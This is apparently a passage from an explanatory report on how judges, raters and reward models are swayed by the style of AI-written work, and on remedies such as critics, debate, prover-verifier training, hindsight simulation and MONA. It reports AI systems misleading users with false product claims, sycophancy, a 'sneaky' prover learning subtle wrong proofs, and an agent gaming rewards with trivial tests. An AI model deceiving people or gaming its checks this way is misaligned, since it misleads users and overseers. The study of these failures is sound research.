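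The advice is partial work because the customer judges it before its result is known. As training continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell. The researchers scored a product that failed the customer's requirement as −1 and buying nothing as 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With Llama 2, the average score eventually fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

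Liang's team also had 200 people shop with one of two assistants. The first was trained on immediate ratings like these, and the second on ratings from simulated customers who had seen how the purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
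| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. The study did not include a version of the assistant without either kind of training, so it can't show how much training on immediate ratings worsened real people's decisions, which is what Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

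*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compares the assistants' statements before and after training. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted, and another language model classified its claims. When the information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used the probabilities the assistant gave to different answers in multiple-choice questions to estimate what it internally treated as true. They concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

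So a model can learn to mislead without cut passages, even when it has the facts. But the simulated customers, like Wen's reward models, could not check what the assistant told them, so these experiments do not test what happens when raters can look up the answer before rating.

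## Preference data and reports from AI systems in use

Outside experiments, huge numbers of people rate and review the work of AI systems, often with something at stake. These ratings and reviews show what people approve of and how that changes over time. But there are seldom gold labels, and nobody assigns style at random, so researchers can rarely tell whether people approved of the work because of its style or because it was also better in other ways.

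### How a leaderboard adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses the **Bradley–Terry model** to turn its visitors' votes between pairs of finished answers into a ranking. If two language models have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equally strong models each win half the time, and a model that is ahead by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

In 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that ran the site, describes an adjustment that adds a style term to the model:

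P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g·z)).

Here z is how far A's answer exceeds B's in a style feature, and g is how strongly voters respond to that feature. LMSYS used four such terms, for length, headings, bold text and lists. Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for the feature, divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference in length therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale.

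The calculation can separate strength from style because each model's style varies between answers. If models win more often on the prompts where their answers are unusually long, g for length will be positive. A model that usually writes long answers will then have a lower strength estimate than it would from the raw votes alone.

Length had by far the largest effect, with g = 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one unit beats an equally strong rival about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but many models are so close together that it can change their order:

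| Rank among all models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus moved further in the rankings when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone than for length alone, even though length has the larger effect per unit. A model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'.

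Small changes in Arena rank mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes can reorder the top of the ranking. So Grok-2 mini's fall from sixth to eighteenth is harder to dismiss than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from sixth to fourth.

The adjustment may also remove too much. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and that an answer may be long because it includes step-by-step reasoning, which can also improve the answer. The adjustment would then treat some real quality as style and penalize models that explain their answers well.

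The adjustment could also remove too little, because its four features don't cover all of style. The site later added emojis and emotional tone to those features, according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. But no such adjustment can make votes measure correctness. If voters accept a wrong answer because it contains an invented statistic, the score of the model that wrote it still rises.

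### Where reward models exaggerate people's preferences

If a reward model scores a feature of style more highly than people do, RLHF will produce more of that feature than people want. To test for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to add more of one feature, such as jargon, to finished answers. The model then rewrote the results to remove the feature, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. For each feature, four reward models and three human judges per question compared the two versions on 100 questions.

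| Feature added | Reward models preferred the version with it | People preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Lists and similar structure | 89.5% | About the same |

The reward models scored structured answers higher about as often as people preferred them. They gave the version with jargon the higher score slightly less than half the time, although most people disliked jargon. They gave vague answers, which mention many things without detail, the higher score about 61% of the time, far more often than people chose them.

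On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in just over half the pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, the percentages in the table would have produced disagreement in

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 49%

of pairs. A reward model's choice was therefore almost useless for predicting whether people would object to the jargon in a particular answer.

The cause may lie partly in the data used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer in list form 65.5% of the time when only one was a list. Jargon in naturally written answers may accompany expertise, so a reward model can predict ratings slightly better by giving it some weight. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon came with no extra expertise, and the same weight led to errors.

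The human figure of 33.7% for length comes from about 100 pairs, so it could be off by roughly 10 points, which is not enough to explain the gap. For jargon, the rewriting prompt specified terms suited to a technically proficient audience, but the judges were online workers, and specialists might have minded the jargon less. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required expertise in language research, so these judges knew the purpose of the test.

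Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared reward models with what people prefer, not with what is true. If people overlook errors in assertive text, as Hosking's crowdworkers did, a reward model that overlooks the same errors will count as matching their preferences. The comparison therefore doesn't measure whether those preferences are wrong.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and these had a different bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the version that agreed more with the user in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did.

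### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, it had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In its first statement about the update, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

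Some of these users were judging partial work. A person who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer immediately, but will not know for months whether the advice was good. Liang's shopping assistants also learned from ratings that users gave before they knew whether the advice was good.

OpenAI does not establish how much the clicks contributed. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change. The update also changed how the model used more recent information and its memory of earlier conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

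Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions of style were thus a better warning than the approval OpenAI had measured among users.

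OpenAI published this account because the release had gone wrong, and it has no reason to publish a similar one each time a tester feels uneasy about a model that turns out fine. The account is therefore not good evidence that testers' impressions are generally reliable. To learn how much weight to give those impressions, a company would need to record them for every release. In OpenAI's account, users rewarded agreement, so the episode also doesn't show that fluent or polished answers deceived anyone.

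### Polished work that colleagues complain about

Workers now also send each other AI-written text. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, coined the word **workslop** in Harvard Business Review for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% said they had encountered such work in the past month, and dealing with each instance took almost two hours on average. About half thought less of the sender's ability. Among people who used AI at work, 18% admitted having sent poor AI-generated work themselves.

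BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. In an infographic, it calls workslop a leadership problem and advertises its own platform as the solution. The company also gives two different sizes for the survey, 1,150 respondents in the infographic and 1,004 in *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*.

Fortune (2025) reports an estimated cost of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. The $9 million total makes sense if only the 40% who receive workslop bear the cost, an average of about $75 a month across all employees. Both figures also depend on how well people remember the time they spent.

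The survey could count only the cases that recipients noticed. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers received empty but polished work, and 40 of them realised it was empty. If better tools made the work more convincing, so that only 30 realised, the next survey would show an apparent improvement. People may also wrongly blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing, and Axios points out that employees produced poor memos and slides long before they had AI tools. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers are annoyed by what they take to be workslop, but weak evidence of how often polish misleads them.

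### Code review when there is more code

A **pull request** is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. It is partial work because a reviewer cannot yet know what trouble the change will cause. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

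The number of people reviewing code had grown much more slowly, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Over the period He and colleagues studied, the review process changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
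| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the newest requests may have been waiting for a decision. They also warn that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic.

Reviewers can merge the same share of changes even as more unsound ones get through. Suppose 90% of changes are sound, and reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones and 55% of the unsound ones. They merge 91% of all changes. Now suppose only 80% are sound, and hurried reviewers still accept 95% of the sound ones but accept 75% of the unsound ones. They still merge 91%, but the unsound changes they accept rise from 5.5% of all changes to 15%.

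If that had happened, developers should have had to undo or repair more of the code later. He and colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

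They also found that AI-authored pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. This means developers seldom use AI to undo changes, or the company seldom labels such requests as AI-authored. It does not show that colleagues undo AI-written code less often.

He and colleagues did not measure how readable or polished the code was, so they can't show that its appearance led hurried reviewers to approve it. An approval without a comment may mean that the code looked good, that it was good, or that the reviewer had many other requests to review. One comparison is slight evidence against the idea that AI-written code makes reviewers less careful. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-authored requests received about 9% more human comments than similar requests by the same developer and took about 20% longer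 from first human review to merging. But the AI-authored requests may have been more complicated in ways the researchers could not measure.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. A few very productive people whose AI-written code goes unreviewed may therefore account for the gap, so there is less reason to think that reviewers in general let such code through unchecked.

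### Research papers that failed a close reading

Reviewers with plenty of time and knowledge can be much harder to impress. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

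One reviewer called the agents' writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the other couldn't quickly tell what was important, even though the researchers had asked the agents to make their papers more accessible. This fits the finding that, among preprints written with AI help, those with more complex prose are less likely to be published. Because the agents' prose wasn't polished, the case doesn't test whether polish can fool an expert.

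The research was weak too. The agents had rejected their most ambitious ideas after small experiments, then presented the failures as general findings. When AI reviewing tools criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, which made the claims fit the evidence better but added no new evidence.

The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. There were also only two papers, although another run on one of the questions using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

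The agents' own automatic reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. This is weak evidence of good judgment because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Another AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as reviewers partly because ordinary conference review is unreliable. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. These figures are consistent with each committee accepting about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of the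 papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each of ten weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is about 65%.

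## Experiments on ways to reduce the errors

Style may sway even a judge who understands the work. Other judges may lack the time or skill to find its faults, hear only from someone who wants it accepted, or have to decide before there is a result to look at. These problems need different remedies. Warnings alone seem to achieve little, since people told to ignore poor audio still preferred candidates with good audio. Making text hard to read does not make people reason better either. The remedies below change what the judge sees or what the author gains by impressing the judge.

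### A common style, scoring rubrics and more time

The most direct remedy for misleading polish is to put all the work into the same style before anyone judges it. In the earlier model of a judge choosing the best of 100 drafts, a judge who gave style three times the weight of quality could expect the winner's quality to be only 0.79 standard deviations above average. Rewriting that removed two thirds of the variation in style would raise this to 1.77, so even imperfect rewriting can be useful.

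Rewriting drafts in a common style removes useful information when polish is a sign of quality. In the earlier example where polish was a useful cue, an editor with nothing else to go on would make 40 mistakes per 100 drafts if they all looked alike, instead of 26. A rewriter may also repair a muddled argument or turn a cautious claim into a flat one, so it is worth checking the new version against the original. And a common style doesn't expose weaknesses in the content. Reviewers overrated a language model's research ideas even though every proposal had the same template and tone.

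A scoring rubric makes a judge answer separate questions before giving an overall verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used one at OpenAI to rate critiques of computer programs. Raters said whether a critique caught a particular bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. They agreed with each other more when they also had a description of a known bug. The experiment didn't compare ratings with and without the rubric, but it suggests that a rubric works better when judges also have a fact to check.

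More time helps only if judges can use it. McAleese's team also had contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language review programs themselves. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers blame short reviews first, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

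Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, likewise found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long people took to check factual claims and how accurate they were. But the times weren't randomly assigned, and people may take longer when they are struggling, so the result doesn't show whether more time would make a hurried judge more accurate.

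### Critiques that point out possible faults

A judge who can recognise a fault but may not notice it could use an assistant that says where to look. McAleese's team trained such an assistant, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. It quotes parts of a program and comments on what might be wrong with them. The training had three main steps:

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
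2. They compared several critiques of each program, knowing which bug they had planted.
3. CriticGPT learned from their ratings through RLHF.

The planted bug, which ordinary RLHF lacks, gives raters a known fault to check each critique against, so they can tell a critique that found the fault from one that merely sounds expert. McAleese and colleagues expected that without it, style would affect the ratings and contractors would find obscure claims hard to check.

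On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred critiques from the model CriticGPT to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews included more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of unaided contractors, but fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques.

Whether a critic is worth using depends on how much harm its extra false alarms do compared with missed bugs. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A reviewer alone catches 10 of the bugs and wrongly objects to 4 sound programs, while a reviewer with a critic catches 16 and wrongly objects to 16. The critic catches 6 more bugs but adds 12 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed bug does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating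 28 critiques and choosing among them with a score that included a bonus for each passage criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but made more spurious complaints. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

They also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, including many unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When raters looked at "flawless" answers again without critiques, they marked down 6%. The comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only the answers it flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of them, it would have exposed faults in the same 6% of all the answers, though raters would not have had to reread the rest.

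All this evidence concerns finished but unchecked work, mostly short programs. The experiment didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings would write better code. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Explanations for one side or both

An explanation may help a judge who lacks knowledge, but it can also be the thing that misleads her. Si and colleagues gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. The workers saw the claim alone or with one of four kinds of help: ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, two explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages with a single explanation. These are the percentages of claims they judged correctly:

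| Help | When the model's single explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

The model's single explanations were right for 78% of the claims. Overall, people with an explanation did about as well as people with the passages (74% and 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Showing people two opposing explanations largely removed this problem but created a new one, because the model could also argue convincingly against a true claim.

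If these percentages held for other models, people would be more accurate on average with two explanations than with one only when the single explanation was right less than 60% of the time. They would be more accurate with the passages than with a single explanation when it was right less than about 70% of the time. With a current model that is right far more often, people would be more accurate on average with the single explanation, but they would still accept most of the model's wrong explanations.

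People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. This check can fail when training makes wrong arguments more consistent, as it did in the disputed 2024 experiment.

### Debate instead of a single adviser

In a debate, two experts argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers compare this with **consultancy**, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

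Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both with people, many of them competitive debaters. The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen's team later used. The experts had read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the website marked as genuine. A judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds,

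which rewards honest probabilities and discourages endless questioning.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Dishonest consultants fooled them in 40% of cases. Judges scored an average of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have done better by declaring the odds even at the start, which scores −1.

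Debate did not remove the influence of style. Michael and colleagues read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and blamed rhetoric or style in 8% of the debates and 8% of the consultancies, only about two sessions of each. In the failed debates, they more often blamed an honest debater for leaving out important evidence (46%) or a judge for stopping after one round (25%). A rule that both sides must get a chance to reply would prevent judges from stopping that early.

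When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at arguing convincingly for false answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result with a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a language model rated most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't read the story were then right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

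Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using language models as judges. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. A simple model that helps explain this treats an argument's appeal as the sum of its evidence and its style. If both debaters argue equally well, their styles cancel out when the judge compares them, leaving the difference in evidence. A consultant argues alone, so there is no opposing style to cancel out. Style also doesn't cancel out if one debater is much more eloquent than the other, but Khan's team measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model.

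The evidence also has to be trustworthy. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was supposed to trust only those that matched. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, the dishonest debater could invent a different story. The invented quotations in the 2024 training experiment show that this can happen. Debate therefore suits questions where someone can check small pieces of evidence, even if nobody has time to check everything. It is less suited to judging whether half a novel will become a good book, because few quotations could settle that question.

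The judges in both earlier experiments started without strong opinions, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate again led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, and mainstream judges benefited more than sceptical ones. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence grew more after consultancy than after debate (20.0% compared with 9.9%).

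A more recent experiment shows that a judge who hears only one side has little protection against being misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models were allowed to lie and could substantially raise or lower belief, but arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. A later correction reversed that model's effect on belief, so a reply from the other side can help even after the persuasion.

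### Training the author to be easy to check

A solution can be right but so badly explained that a hurried reader can't tell. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. They used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family: a large **prover**, which writes solutions, and a small **verifier**, which scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

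Each round of training had two stages. First, the verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from the starting prover and provers of earlier rounds. Then the prover practised on other problems in two roles, one helpful and one "sneaky". Let V be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem and role. When V is positive, the prover's reward is:

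| Role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +V | −V |
| Sneaky | −V | +V |

Any solution that scores no better than average receives a reward of −1. Both roles learn to be convincing, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with incorrect solutions. In the next round, the verifier trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to reject the tricks that worked. Ordinary RLHF has no such opponent, so it can keep rewarding a model for exploiting a flaw in the reward model throughout training.

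To see whether the solutions had also become easier for people to check, Kirchner's team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. The first solutions came from a prover trained only to get right answers. It solved the most problems, but began to solve each one in several ways, and its writing became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round, until they could judge its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

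The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a **legibility tax**. They suggest developers might avoid it by letting a model work out its answer in one text and write a checkable proof in another.

The sneaky prover is more worrying. Contractors judged its solutions less accurately as training went on, because its mistakes grew subtler. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer could use such a model to produce hard examples for training critics, as McAleese's contractors did by planting bugs, but someone else could use it to deceive people.

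Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its size in the main runs. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to check. The researchers could not rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

Fluency is useful here because it makes mistakes visible. A pleasant style alone would not do this, and a reader may feel that a wrong proof is easy to follow and accept it. The method also requires known answers, so it suits maths or programs with thorough tests much better than drafts whose value won't be clear for years.

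### Asking for the verdict after the consequences

When a judge can't know the result yet, one remedy is to wait for it. In the photograph experiments, feedback on past advice helped people stop trusting confident but mistaken advisers. But training a model may require thousands of judgments, and waiting for real results could mean letting thousands of people buy bad televisions. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, another model simulates what happens next, and only then does the customer rate the conversation.

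The important feature is that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product. Suppose a suitable television is worth 0.8 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and that no television in the shop is suitable. An assistant that lies may leave the customer 90% sure that she has bought a suitable one. Her expected value before she finds out is

0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62,

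which beats the 0 she would get from an honest assistant. If a simulator then shows her the outcome and gets it right 90% of the time, the average for the lie falls to 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.82. Lying would pay only if the simulator wrongly reported a suitable television more than about 56% of the time. It can therefore make many mistakes without rewarding persuasion, as long as the assistant can't influence them.

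In the user study described earlier, hindsight training led to much better purchases. Liang's team also found that when the assistant had this training, the satisfaction ratings people gave straight after the conversation predicted the true value of their decisions. There was no significant correlation for the assistant without it.

Hindsight training showed signs of wider benefits. On a standard test of language models' trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The rate of sycophantic answers changed by less than two percentage points with either method.

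The user study was simple in ways that favour the method. It used ten shopping scenarios and assistant replies written in advance, and a table showed whether each product met the requirement. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they wouldn't have discovered that an assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. For a half-finished novel, the simulator would have to forecast how readers will respond. The author's charm might not influence that forecast, but it could still be wrong, and nobody could check it until readers had the finished book.

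### Approving one step at a time

Outcomes can mislead as well, if the system being trained can tamper with the way people measure them. MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues described earlier, deals with this by keeping observed outcomes out of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward for a step plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it to maximise only

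immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

One of their experiments involves an agent that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn a reward if they are correct, however little they cover, and the program earns one if it passes them. With invented numbers, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
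|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total in ordinary training** | **1.5** | **2.0** |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Total for the first step in MONA** | **1.6** | **1.1** |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy, while MONA favours thorough ones. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that all had the same correct output. Its programs scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training but did much better on the separate tests.

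Overseers with better foresight produced better results, although even noisy foresight could work well. When the approval depended on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn to cheat over several steps. This is compatible with RLHS, which adds outcomes to the feedback, because those outcomes are simulated and the assistant can't alter them. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from elaborate forecasts such as prediction markets, so a simulator that never sees the agent's real results might also serve as an overseer.

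Because MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, it can also stop an agent from learning moves as good and baffling as AlphaGo's. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

Reward hacking can also still happen within a single step. If a well-written note led the overseer in the example to raise her approval of the trivial tests from 0.1 to 0.8, their total would be 1.8, and the agent would learn to write them after all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with methods that help the overseer judge each step. A critic or an opposing debater could provide that help.
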